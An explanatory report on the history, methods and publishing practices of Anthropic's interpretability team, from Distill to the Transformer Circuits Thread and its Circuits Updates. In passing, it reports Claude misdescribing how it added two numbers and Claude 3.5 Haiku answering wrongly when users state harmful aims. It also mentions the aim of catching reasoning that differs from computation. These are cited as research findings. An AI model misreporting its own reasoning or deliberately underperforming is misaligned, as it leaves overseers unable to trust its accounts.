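# Anthropic's interpretability team: its growth, organization and way of publishing

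## What the team does and how research of this kind is usually published

Anthropic's interpretability team "studies how large language models work internally as a foundation for AI safety", according to the company's current description. Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, such as the Claude models developed by Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. The company's *Research* page lists interpretability as one of seven teams, alongside teams that work on alignment (keeping models helpful, honest and harmless), economics and stress-testing models. The interpretability team's stated goal is to explain the models' behavior and use those explanations to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose written reasoning differs from what it computes. Its early work mapped the models' mechanisms. It now puts more of its effort into present-day safety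 problems, a change that Lindsey (2026) set out in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026.

The team is large for a group that does exploratory research. One of its reports, from March 2025, has 27 authors. It publishes most of its work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, opened in December 2021, rather than in journals or conference proceedings. This raises the questions of how a team this large organizes research whose results nobody can plan, and how publishing on its own site affects the team and its readers.

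### Why a network's makers do not know how it works

Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote it to do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. The developers of a neural network instead choose a general design, collect text, and run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the network predicts the next word well. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should make its predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, states that developers design the training but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei borrows a phrase from Anthropic co-founder Chris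 Olah to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built", much as a gardener sets the conditions for a plant but cannot foresee its exact shape.

A model's developers have every number in the network and can record every intermediate value while it runs, but these numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out either. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that roughly estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. But when they asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

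Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. The team's first report on the Thread, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program into source code that a person can read. Sharkey and colleagues divide this reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. By their standard, researchers understand a network's decision-making when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Mechanistic work aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, whereas much other interpretability research aims to explain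 why a model made one particular decision.

### Features, superposition and the tools for finding them

The team looks for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts, such as a place or a programming error. It does so because neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, proved hard to interpret in language models. Each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, as Anthropic explained to general readers in May 2024.

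The best-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a pattern whose strongest activity occurs almost only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also appears when the model reads about the bridge in Japanese, Greek or Russian, or receives a photograph of it, although the researchers had searched using only text. To test whether the pattern affects what the model writes, they increased its activity. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic then put this version online for 24 hours. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*, it typically recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars.

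A feature's name is a human summary, and it can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on the report, objects that most of the time when the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature is also weakly active on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. The label fits when the feature is strongly active but becomes less reliable as the activity weakens.

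The usual explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. On this view, a network represents the Golden Gate Bridge as a pattern across many neurons that also help represent unrelated concepts. The overlap does little harm because few of those concepts come up at the same time.

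Much of the team's work starts from this hypothesis, which is now in dispute. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it, some of which Cammarata had helped to find with Olah in 2019. In preliminary audits of one openly available language model, Cammarata's group estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most older studies looked at what activates it, so their figure does not directly contradict the older findings. Cammarata calls the larger claim a working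 hypothesis. If it holds, researchers could study neurons directly and would have less need of the tools that the team spent years building.

The main such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. This method is also called dictionary learning. The largest autoencoder in Templeton and colleagues' study had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one word or piece of a word. The autoencoder only numbers the features (the bridge feature is number 31,164,353). People, or another AI model, then read the passages on which a feature is active and propose a name. The list is far from complete, and Anthropic estimated in 2024 that finding all of the model's features this way would take much more computing power than training the model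 had.

To show how a model uses its features, the team developed the attribution graph, a diagram with arrows showing which features influenced which others as the model answered one prompt. In an example Anthropic published, Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It first activated features for Texas, which then led it to answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

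Such a graph describes the original model only indirectly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a substitute out of features that imitates the model, draw the graph from the substitute, and then intervene in the original model to test whether it responds as the graph predicts. The model's responses mostly match the predictions. Even on short prompts, the method captures only part of the computation, and in 2025 a researcher needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words.

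### The usual route of a machine-learning paper

Most machine-learning researchers publish at conferences, which are as important in this field as journals are in others. NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) is one of the largest, and its rules are typical.

Many authors first post their paper online as a preprint, without peer review, usually on the server arXiv, where moderators check only its subject and form. The preprint makes the result available at once and establishes its date, which matters when several groups are working on the same idea. The field treats preprints as part of its literature. NeurIPS (2025) treated arXiv papers the same as published ones when it told authors which recent work they had to compare theirs with.

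The authors also submit the paper to a conference, which sets one deadline for all submissions so that the organizers can assign them to reviewers in one round. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set May 6 as the deadline for full papers and September 24 as the date for decisions, twenty weeks later. Every author needs an up-to-date profile on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing. NeurIPS (2026) uses these profiles to detect conflicts of interest, such as a reviewer being a colleague of one of the authors.

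The paper then goes through peer review, in which independent experts assess it before the conference accepts it. They look for errors, missing comparisons and claims the evidence doesn't support, and the authors can respond. NeurIPS doesn't tell authors and reviewers each other's names, and it asks authors to cite their own earlier papers in the third person (NeurIPS, 2026). Anonymity lets reviewers criticize freely and keeps a famous name or employer from counting in a paper's favor. A reviewer who has already seen the preprint, however, knows who wrote it. Reviewers judge whether the evidence in the paper supports its argument, but they don't normally repeat the experiments.

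NeurIPS (2026) also limits papers to nine pages, including figures but not references or technical appendices, and the organizers do not review longer ones. The limit saves reviewers time and forces authors to decide what their main claim is. It suits a paper that tests one method against others, but it is awkward for a study that describes dozens of separate observations inside one model, because most of them end up in an appendix.

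The usual route ends in a fixed PDF. Everyone who cites the paper refers to the same pages, and a copy on any computer stays readable without the authors' help. But readers can't interact with its figures. Ameisen and colleagues report that an attribution graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after the researchers have cut it down, and a printed figure can show only a small, simplified part. In the web version of the report by Templeton and colleagues, readers can click a feature's number to see a larger, random sample of the passages on which it is active, so a skeptical reader can check whether the printed examples are unusually favorable.

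The team publishes its reports on the Thread without submitting them for anonymous review or keeping to a page limit. Anthropic's researchers decide when a report is ready, how long it should be and which parts are interactive.

### What outsiders can know about the team

No independent body documents how the team works, so most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the team is seen. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain an advantage over its competitors. The company's statements are good evidence of what the team set out to do and when it published, but weaker evidence of how well the work went, except where the company admits limits, as it often does.

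Author lists are harder to slant, because they name people and often mark their roles. The list in Elhage and colleagues' report has 25 names and marks three as core research contributors and four as core infrastructure contributors, with one person in both groups. It also includes Amodei, who ran the company. An author list therefore records who helped with a project, but it is a poor measure of the team's size, and it omits anyone who spent the year on work that was never published.

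Job advertisements show what kinds of staff the company wanted, but not how many people it then hired. An Anthropic advertisement reposted by a job site names Olah as the team's research lead and lists the publications the team considers notable. Anthropic's May 2024 announcement invited applications from managers as well as research scientists and engineers, while its March 2025 announcement mentioned only scientists and engineers. In press interviews, such as an episode of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* to which the reposted advertisement refers readers, journalists choose the questions, though the researchers still choose what to disclose. A newer source, Anthropic's S-1, covers the company as a whole. An S-1 is the document in which a company describes its business and risks to American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in October, in *Anthropic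 Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic had filed it.

Templeton and colleagues did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off certain plots, for reasons of safety and competition. Anthropic does not release the numbers that make up its Claude models, so outsiders cannot search Claude 3 Sonnet for the bridge feature and check whether it behaves as the report describes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that anyone can use to draw attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, whose numbers are free to download. This lets outsiders test the method, though they still cannot check what the team found in Claude.

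Outsiders learn about the team's budget, its share of the company's computing power, its internal disagreements and the projects it dropped only when somebody at Anthropic writes about them. This is a serious gap for anyone studying how to organize exploratory research, since most exploratory projects presumably fail and the public record consists largely of those that succeeded.

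## From the journal Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread, 2016 to 2022

Chris Olah helped develop the team's way of publishing at Distill, an online machine learning journal, and brought much of it to Anthropic in 2021. This meant putting long articles with interactive figures online while the research was still at an early stage, with comments from outside researchers underneath.

### A journal for explanations

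Before Distill, Olah wrote a personal blog about deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Olah (2017) announced that this kind of writing would move to the new journal. By then, people had read the blog's articles more than two million times, and some university courses used them.

Distill published its first articles in 2016 and formally launched on March 20, 2017. Its founding editors were Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In their launch announcement in *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that notations, visualizations and explanations are central to science. Y Combinator's launch announcement, also titled *Distill*, mentions early articles on neural networks that generate handwriting and on t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat page. Readers of the t-SNE article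 could change the method's settings and watch the picture change. The journal was independent, but its supporters included OpenAI, which announced in its own *Distill* (2017) that one of its staff would join the steering committee and another would help with funding.

Distill had an unusual form of peer review. It gave its reviewers a worksheet that listed better explanations, conceptual progress and new interfaces as research contributions, alongside new results. Reviewers and editors commented on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. When Distill published an article, it also made the article's GitHub page public so that anyone could read the reviews. Experts could continue to raise problems after publication.

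The journal stayed small. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists 13 papers, several by Olah and the same few co-authors. The community was so small that the editors often knew the people whose work they were judging. They wrote in *Distill Update 2018* that they often had to bring in independent acting editors to resolve conflicts of interest, and expected the problem to shrink as the editorial team grew.

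### The Circuits thread of 2020

In March 2020 Distill opened "Thread: Circuits", which became the model for Anthropic's site. The thread covered InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons. The organizers thought a group could work through a network of this size one neuron at a time, explaining what each does and how it connects to the others.

A typical finding in this research concerned one small family of neurons, such as those that detect curves, and few conferences would have considered that a subject for a paper. Distill therefore invited short articles on single circuits (groups of connected neurons that do a job together) and printed critical comments by experts in neighboring fields between them. The organizers ran this thread of articles through an open Slack channel, where newcomers could ask for a small project. They described the contents as "early stage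 exploratory research" and the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays. They also wrote that the format might turn out to be terrible. The thread ran until April 2021 and had nine articles and nine named contributors.

Review was looser in the thread than in the rest of the journal. People who had already written for the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed with each other. Readers had to rely more on the published criticism than on anyone rejecting weak work.

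### Why the editors stopped

On July 2, 2021, the editors suspended Distill for a year, and the pause later became indefinite. They explained why in *Distill Hiatus* (2021), which Olah drafted with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

Distill's founders had hoped that a proper journal would earn academic credit for people who wrote interactive articles, and that more people would then write them. After four years the editors no longer believed this. They found that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They saw the main obstacles as the enormous amount of work such articles take and the shortage of people good at both science and design, rather than the lack of a venue.

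The editors, unpaid volunteers with other jobs, did much of that work. On some early articles they spent more than 50 hours improving diagrams and prose, about as long as it would take to write a short article themselves. Their advice often came too late, after the author had settled the basic structure. The role was also awkward, because an editor who had championed an author for weeks then had to accept or reject the result. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have been fair credit for the effort but would have left the editors judging their own papers. Several volunteers burned out, and review became slow, much as it is at an ordinary journal.

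The editors' own articles caused similar trouble. Few people wanted to write in this form, and many of those who did were editors, so the editors wrote a good share of the journal's articles. Critics took this as a sign of corruption. The editors kept several of their own articles out of the journal for this reason, although they thought readers would have found them valuable.

The editors concluded that most articles would do better as self-published work. They granted that journal review can catch errors, spare readers weak papers, give junior researchers feedback, make rival groups answer each other's criticism and, when it is anonymous, treat authors more equally. But they doubted that it does these things well enough to be worthwhile. They thought most papers interest only a few specialists, the same people a journal would ask to review them. Reviewers put in far more effort when they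 believed that a paper mattered and that others would see their review as a contribution. The editors also preferred the informal review that many authors already arrange by sending drafts to colleagues, because the authors want it done quickly and the colleagues try to help rather than decide whether the paper should be published.

This argument comes from experience at one small journal, and the editors gave no figures on how many errors either kind of review catches. Informal review also works best for authors who know many experts, as Olah did but a student at a little-known university may not. A friend who reads a draft has some reason to be gentle. The editors acknowledged the needs of junior researchers and wanted to meet them in other ways, but did not say how.

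They suggested that authors who wanted a neutral venue publish each project on its own website, as the researcher David Ha and his collaborators had done for the paper "World Models". Many Distill articles had authors from several institutions, and a paper on one organization's blog can look as if it belongs mainly to that organization. arXiv is neutral but accepts only static documents.

### The Thread opens

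Less than six months later, on December 22, 2021, the team at Anthropic published its first report on such a site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team explained on the home page that it thought interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles, which it would previously have sent to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, it was following Ha's example.

In the first report, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues argued more fully for interactive figures. Without them, a researcher must rely on summary statistics, which hide most of what happens in something as complicated as a neural network. With a good interface, the researcher can look quickly through the network's activity and internal numbers, both to find new patterns and to check old ones. The argument is about doing research, but it also applies to publishing, because readers who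 can use the same figures can look for patterns that the authors missed.

The Transformer Circuits Thread had its own web address and design, and the team allowed for publishing joint work with other institutions there. But it was less neutral than Distill's editors had recommended, because everyone who wrote the first report worked at Anthropic.

With the report, the team published a set of exercises, descriptions of two software tools and a series of videos. The exercises were problems that the researchers had found useful for building their own intuition. In the videos, they talked through unfinished ideas for colleagues elsewhere. They asked viewers of the *Transformer Circuit Videos* to treat them like talks on early results at a research group's meeting, with errors very possible. In *transformer circuits*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, one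 participant called the combination of a paper with videos "interestingly novel". A member of the team explained that the paper covered roughly the first half of the series and that a second paper would cover the rest.

In the report, Elhage and colleagues studied language models with at most two layers, while GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96. They also left out a type of layer that normally holds two-thirds of a model's parameters, an omission they called a major weakness. These simplifications let them explain the models almost completely. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", components that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Barack Obama" and the word "Barack" comes up again, an induction head finds the word that followed it the first time and makes "Obama" more likely to come next.

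By February 2023 the team had added a summary of follow-up research by other groups to the page, and at some point it also corrected a diagram meant to show how strongly the components of a two-layer model build on each other. To speed up a calculation, the team's software had changed the order in which it multiplied several matrices (tables of numbers), which is valid for some quantities but not for the one in the diagram. The error made the model look simpler than it was. Peer reviewers would probably have missed it, since it was in the code and could not be detected from the paper's text. The team showed the old and new diagrams together on the page and explained the mathematical mistake, whereas journals often publish corrections separately from the article.

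### Garcon and PySvelte

One of the two tools was Garcon, which Nelson Elhage wrote with help from Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Researchers usually study a small model in a notebook, a document for running code and seeing the results, where they can read any value inside the model. This doesn't work when a model is too large for one computer, as Anthropic's largest models were.

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how the tool solves the problem. A researcher types a single command to start a server that loads the model across as many processors as it needs. Then, in an ordinary notebook, the researcher picks a named point inside the model and attaches a short piece of code to it. When the model next processes a text, the code records or changes the values at that point. For instance, it can set one neuron to zero to show what the model does without it.

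The attached code runs on the server, so researchers running large experiments don't have to send all the intermediate values back to the notebook, which would take orders of magnitude longer. For example, to find out what a neuron responds to, they may run millions of passages through the model and save the ten that activate the neuron most. Garcon updates this list as the model processes the passages.

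Garcon had only about 1,000 lines of code, although it relied heavily on software that Anthropic had already built for its models. By the end of 2021 the team used it for almost all of its interpretability work, and other teams at the company had adopted it too. It was useful even for small models, because nobody had to wait for a model to load when the server was already running. Elhage and Catherine Olsson also built an internal website on top of it, where colleagues could edit a text and immediately see how the model's activity changed. The published results do not rely on the website, but the team said it was very important for developing its ideas.

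The small group spent time on tools before it had published anything. Exploratory research consists of many small experiments, most of which presumably lead nowhere, so a few people can explore widely only if each experiment takes little effort. Garcon made experiments easier to run. It also let the researchers check ideas from toy models on large ones, which is how they came to believe that induction heads matter in both.

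Olah built the other tool, PySvelte. It connects Python, which researchers use for most of their analysis, with the code needed for interactive figures on a website. This let the team put figures on the Thread with the same tools it used to explore models. The team released PySvelte's code publicly. It only described Garcon, because Garcon's code depended too closely on Anthropic's internal systems to be useful elsewhere, and it invited other laboratories to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar.

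### Who did the work

The team's first large reports have long author lists, but a few people did most of the research.

| Report | Published | Authors | Core research contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | December 2021 | 25 | Elhage, Nanda, Olsson |
| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | March 2022 | 26 | Olsson, Elhage, Nanda |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | September 2022 | 16 | Elhage, Hume, Olsson, Schiefer, Wattenberg |

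Olah is the contact author of all three and led the first. According to its contributions statement, the ideas came out of a year of conversations and experiments between Olah, Elhage, Olsson and Neel Nanda, and nobody could fully separate their contributions. Nanda later left Anthropic and recorded a three-hour video about the report. In the accompanying post, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls the report a team effort by everyone at the company and promises to say which parts are a waste of time and which do or don't replicate.

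The second report, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), depended even more on one person, Olsson, who did most of the research with Olah as mentor. It examined whether induction heads explain much of a language model's ability to learn from the text it has just read. The research involved 34 models and more than 50,000 experiments in which the researchers switched off a single component. Olsson relied heavily on Garcon to collect the data.

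The other twenty or so authors were listed largely because interpretability researchers need models to study. The contributions statements credit most of Anthropic's technical staff with building the system that trained the models. Tom Henighan and Nova DasSarma ran the computing cluster, and DasSarma helped the interpretability researchers run unusual jobs on it. Ben Mann set up a secure way to share visualizations inside the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, suggested how to structure the argument of the second report and collected some of its data.

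The team credited engineering work from the start. The 2021 author list marks Henighan, Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Elhage as core infrastructure contributors, and the contributions statement has separate paragraphs for tools, visualizations, model training and the cluster. These credits show who did the work, but not whether the company paid or promoted engineers on the same terms as scientists.

The third author list, for *Toy Models*, is ten names shorter, although the core group had grown. Brown, Mann, Joseph and DasSarma, who all co-wrote the first two reports, appear in the acknowledgments instead. The list is probably shorter because the experiments used tiny networks, which needed neither the company's large models nor much of its cluster.

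Martin Wattenberg, who was at Harvard, gave detailed feedback on the 2021 report and was then a core contributor to *Toy Models*. Distill's editors had regretted that a journal makes it hard for a helpful reader to become an author, because that reader might be needed to review the paper. The Thread didn't require reviewers, so a reader of one report could become an author of the next.

### Comments in place of reviews

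Two Distill experiments, the Circuits thread and a discussion among researchers of a single disputed paper, gave the team the idea of publishing comments. For its report on induction heads, the team invited comments from outside researchers who were studying the same thing. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that his group had found induction heads in its own two-layer models. The group replaced parts of the mechanism with idealized versions and measured how much of their effect on the model's predictions remained. The idealized version of the first of the two components recovered 99% of the effect. For the second, it recovered about 65%, and a more elaborate rule recovered a further 10%. So the published description was right in outline but left out some of what the second component does.

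Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in publicly available models and built an interactive page to display them. He also disagreed with a speculation in the report about how much text a model must process at once before induction heads form. He argued that the amount depends more on the data than on the model, and he doubted that the question was worth much research.

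The report shows why the team wanted a format like this. Olsson and colleagues included tables rating the strength of their evidence, and for large models they had only correlational evidence for the main claim. They published anyway, partly to establish a norm of reporting inconclusive evidence. Conference reviewers might have asked them to weaken the claim or gather more evidence, but on the Thread they could share it early and point out its weaknesses.

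### Toy Models of Superposition as a publication

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether superposition occurs in neural networks at all. They built networks so small that they could define the features themselves. Each network receives a list of numbers x, one for each feature, compresses it into a shorter list and then tries to restore the original:

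x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is the matrix that compresses the list, Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, which expands the list again, b holds adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, with more weight on the features the researchers declared important.

In the opening example, the network receives five features but has only two numbers, or dimensions, to store them in. If all the features are active most of the time, it stores the two most important ones and does not store the other three. If each feature is rarely active, it stores more than two by letting them overlap, which causes a little interference. This is superposition, and here the researchers know for certain what the features are. They thought it "very unclear" how far the results would carry over to real networks, and researchers still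 disputed this in 2026.

The web page runs to about 140,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words, including equations, comments and appendices, which is several times the length of a nine-page conference paper. The extra length left room for side topics, such as the geometric shapes that features form and possible links to other puzzles in machine learning. Readers could use two notebooks to rerun some of the main figures. The notebooks didn't cover everything, because the team had to rewrite code that ran only on its own systems.

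Outside researchers had already reproduced much of the paper before it was published. The team had shown an early draft to researchers it had been talking to and invited comments. Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, Tom McGrath at DeepMind, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI, and Spencer Becker-Kahn at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford each reproduced several of the main plots. Wu and Mossing did so with "very little fuss". All of them wrote their own code from the description in the draft, which tested whether the description was complete and ruled out a quirk in Anthropic's software as the source of the results.

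Some of them reported new results. Sachan's group found that replacing ReLU with another function gives quite different results. McGrath exactly solved the smallest version of the network, which has two features and one dimension, and found a solution in which the network stores both features in nearly the same way and so confuses them. In a reply below McGrath's comment, the authors said they hadn't realized this could happen with unrelated features.

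This process was stricter than ordinary peer review in one respect, because outsiders repeated the experiments. It was also friendlier, since the authors chose commenters they already knew, everyone signed their names, and no commenter could block publication. The experiments were easy to repeat because the network could be described in one line of mathematics and run on a laptop. Outsiders would have found it much harder to replicate a study of one of Anthropic's large models, whose internals only the company could examine.

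More comments arrived after publication. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, had followed up on the report's suggestion about how to recover the overlapping features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data made from known features, and it recovered those features almost exactly. Their results on a small real language model were inconclusive. The updated *Toy Models* includes this work in its discussion of related research, and sparse autoencoders later became the team's main tool.

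Nanda, by then an outside researcher, tested another assumption in the report, that networks represent each feature as a direction in the space of their activity. Other researchers, Wattenberg among them, had studied a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network seemed to keep track of the board, but simple methods that look for directions couldn't identify which squares held black pieces and which held white. Olah predicted that the directions existed and that people had looked for the wrong features. Nanda found the directions. The network represents each square as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white. Nanda had co-written the team's earlier reports and was hardly neutral, but the prediction went against the evidence at the time and could easily have failed.

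The web page for *Toy Models* differs slightly from the one published in September 2022 because the team adds comments and edits the text. That month the team also posted PDF versions on arXiv of *Toy Models* and the report on induction heads, which had been on the Thread since March. The team suggests a citation that lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. Distill's citations have the same form but add a DOI, a permanent identifier that continues to work if a page moves, while the Thread's have only a web address. The arXiv copy of *Toy Models* is safer to cite for the claims made in 2022, but it lacks the later comments on sparse autoencoders and Othello.

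## The Circuits Updates: publishing unfinished work since 2023

In May 2023 the team added a second, less formal series to the Thread, the Circuits Updates. Each issue collects short signed notes on research that isn't ready for a long report or never will be. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's early thoughts at a lab meeting, not a finished paper. It has repeated this request in later issues, and had made a similar one to viewers of its videos in 2021.

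In the first issue, the team announced that it was building software for a large, systematic test of dictionary learning, because it had concluded from early experiments that superposition would not be easy to undo. This was more than four months before it published the first large results. The researchers also wrote that they didn't really know what a feature was, although their whole approach depended on the idea, and that they had found sparse autoencoders fragile and sensitive to their settings.

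### What the notes contain

Some notes describe methods that failed. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on each feature's activity to keep most features inactive, but the penalty also makes the active features weaker than they should be. In Anthropic's February 2024 issue, four researchers described a "tanh" penalty, which levels off so that a strongly active feature is penalized no more if it becomes stronger still. The tanh penalty gave better results on the usual measures, often by a wide margin, but the features were much harder to interpret, and some were active more than 10% of the time. The researchers couldn't fix this despite significant effort and gave up on the method. A conference would probably not have accepted a paper about it, but the note could keep another group from repeating the attempt.

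Other notes show the team changing its mind. In very large autoencoders, more than half of the features could "die", meaning that they stopped activating and wasted computing power. In the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton recommended a remedy called ghost grads, which pushes dead features toward whatever the active ones fail to capture. It left few dead features, often none, but roughly doubled the computing power needed. In February, Tom Conerly reported that a bug in the team's code had treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Surprisingly, the bug had improved the results. Conerly added that ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger ones.

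In Anthropic's March 2024 issue, the team withdrew several earlier recommendations because other improvements had made them unnecessary. By April it no longer used ghost grads, and it added notices to the old notes saying its views had changed. Anyone who followed the January advice to use ghost grads may have doubled their computation for a method that its inventors dropped within about three months. But a paper submitted in January and reviewed on NeurIPS's schedule would have come out after the team had stopped using the method.

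The second issue, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), corrected the first. In May 2023 the team had presented a small model as an example of superposition among attention heads, the components a language model uses to look back at earlier words. The model had learned patterns of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current word is B, the next word is C", but the researchers did not understand how. The July issue explained that two heads are enough for a large number of such patterns. One head predicts C whenever the current word is B, and the other cancels the prediction unless A has appeared. The researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word.

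The team also uses the series to suggest research ideas to others. In its January 2024 list of open problems, it invited outsiders to build a small model that demonstrably does not use superposition, which would provide an alternative to the team's central hypothesis. Some notes are opinion pieces, such as Olah's comparison of very rare features to dark matter in the July 2024 issue. An autoencoder's 13 million features covered some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude can also discuss the city's small coffee shops. Olah estimated from this that the model has at least a hundred times as many features, and suspected that researchers might never be able to find most of them.

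Some issues include a digest of new comments on older reports, so readers don't have to return to the original pages to find them. Many also include reviews of other groups' papers.

### How often the issues appear

Anthropic's index of the Thread lists 19 issues up to June 2026, and another followed in October.

| Year | Issues | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | May, July |
| 2024 | 8 | January to April, June to September |
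| 2025 | 7 | January, April, July to November |
| 2026 | 3 | May, June, October |

In August 2025 Anthropic called the Circuits Updates "monthly updates", which was accurate for the second half of that year but not for the whole series. Several gaps fall around large reports. Between July 2023 and January 2024 the team published no updates but did release *Towards Monosemanticity*, its first large study using sparse autoencoders. It also skipped May 2024 and March 2025, when other large reports came out. The same people write the updates and the reports, so they probably had less time for updates when a report was nearly finished.

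The decline in 2026 is harder to interpret. The shift toward present-day safety problems that Lindsey described could mean fewer notes on the details of training autoencoders. But the team had also begun to publish more of its preliminary work separately. A few informal notes had their own pages as early as 2022, and this became common from October 2024. For example, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) is about a one-layer model, a subject that might have gone into an Update in 2023. Other notes appeared on the blog of Anthropic's alignment researchers. The number of issues is therefore a poor measure of how much unfinished work the team released.

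An issue's length is also a poor measure of how much work it reports. The April 2024 issue has eight notes and reviews of four outside papers, while the October 2026 issue has one note of three paragraphs, though the February 2024 issue was also short. A single note can describe a substantial study. The November 2025 issue consists of one note, by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*), on why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% when they added a harmful purpose. Suppressing one feature connected with refusal raised accuracy to 93%.

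### One issue: April 2024

Anthropic's April 2024 issue mixes technical instructions with a history essay, a note on staffing and a plan for a working group on models that would be easier to interpret. Its most practical note is a recipe by Conerly, Templeton and three colleagues for training sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder receives a list of numbers x, the model's activity at one point, and rebuilds it from features:

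f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Df + c

Here f lists how active each feature is, the matrix E detects the features, each column of the matrix D is the pattern that one feature adds to the result, and b and c are adjustable constants. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖Dᵢ‖

The first part measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second is the penalty on active features, weighted by λ.

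The main change from the team's 2023 method was the factor ‖Dᵢ‖, the length of a feature's column. The team had fixed every column's length at one, but now let it vary and penalized activity times length, which is how much the feature contributes to x′. If the penalty ignored length, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making every fᵢ smaller and every column longer.

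The authors suggested default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 200,000 |
| Examples per step | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Learning rate (the size of each adjustment) | 0.00005, falling to zero over the last 20% of steps |
| λ | 5, rising from zero over the first 5% of steps |

The team also rescaled the data so that a given λ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes. In one test on a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features from about 82 to 9, but increased the reconstruction error from about 10% to 25%. With the new method, the team could train autoencoders with millions of features, of which fewer than 1% died. The older method often produced many dead or nearly identical features at large sizes.

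The team admitted that they hadn't tested every choice separately and had picked one starting value "in an unprincipled way". They generally welcomed any change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, although a low loss was not their real goal. Researchers who want to train an autoencoder need such details.

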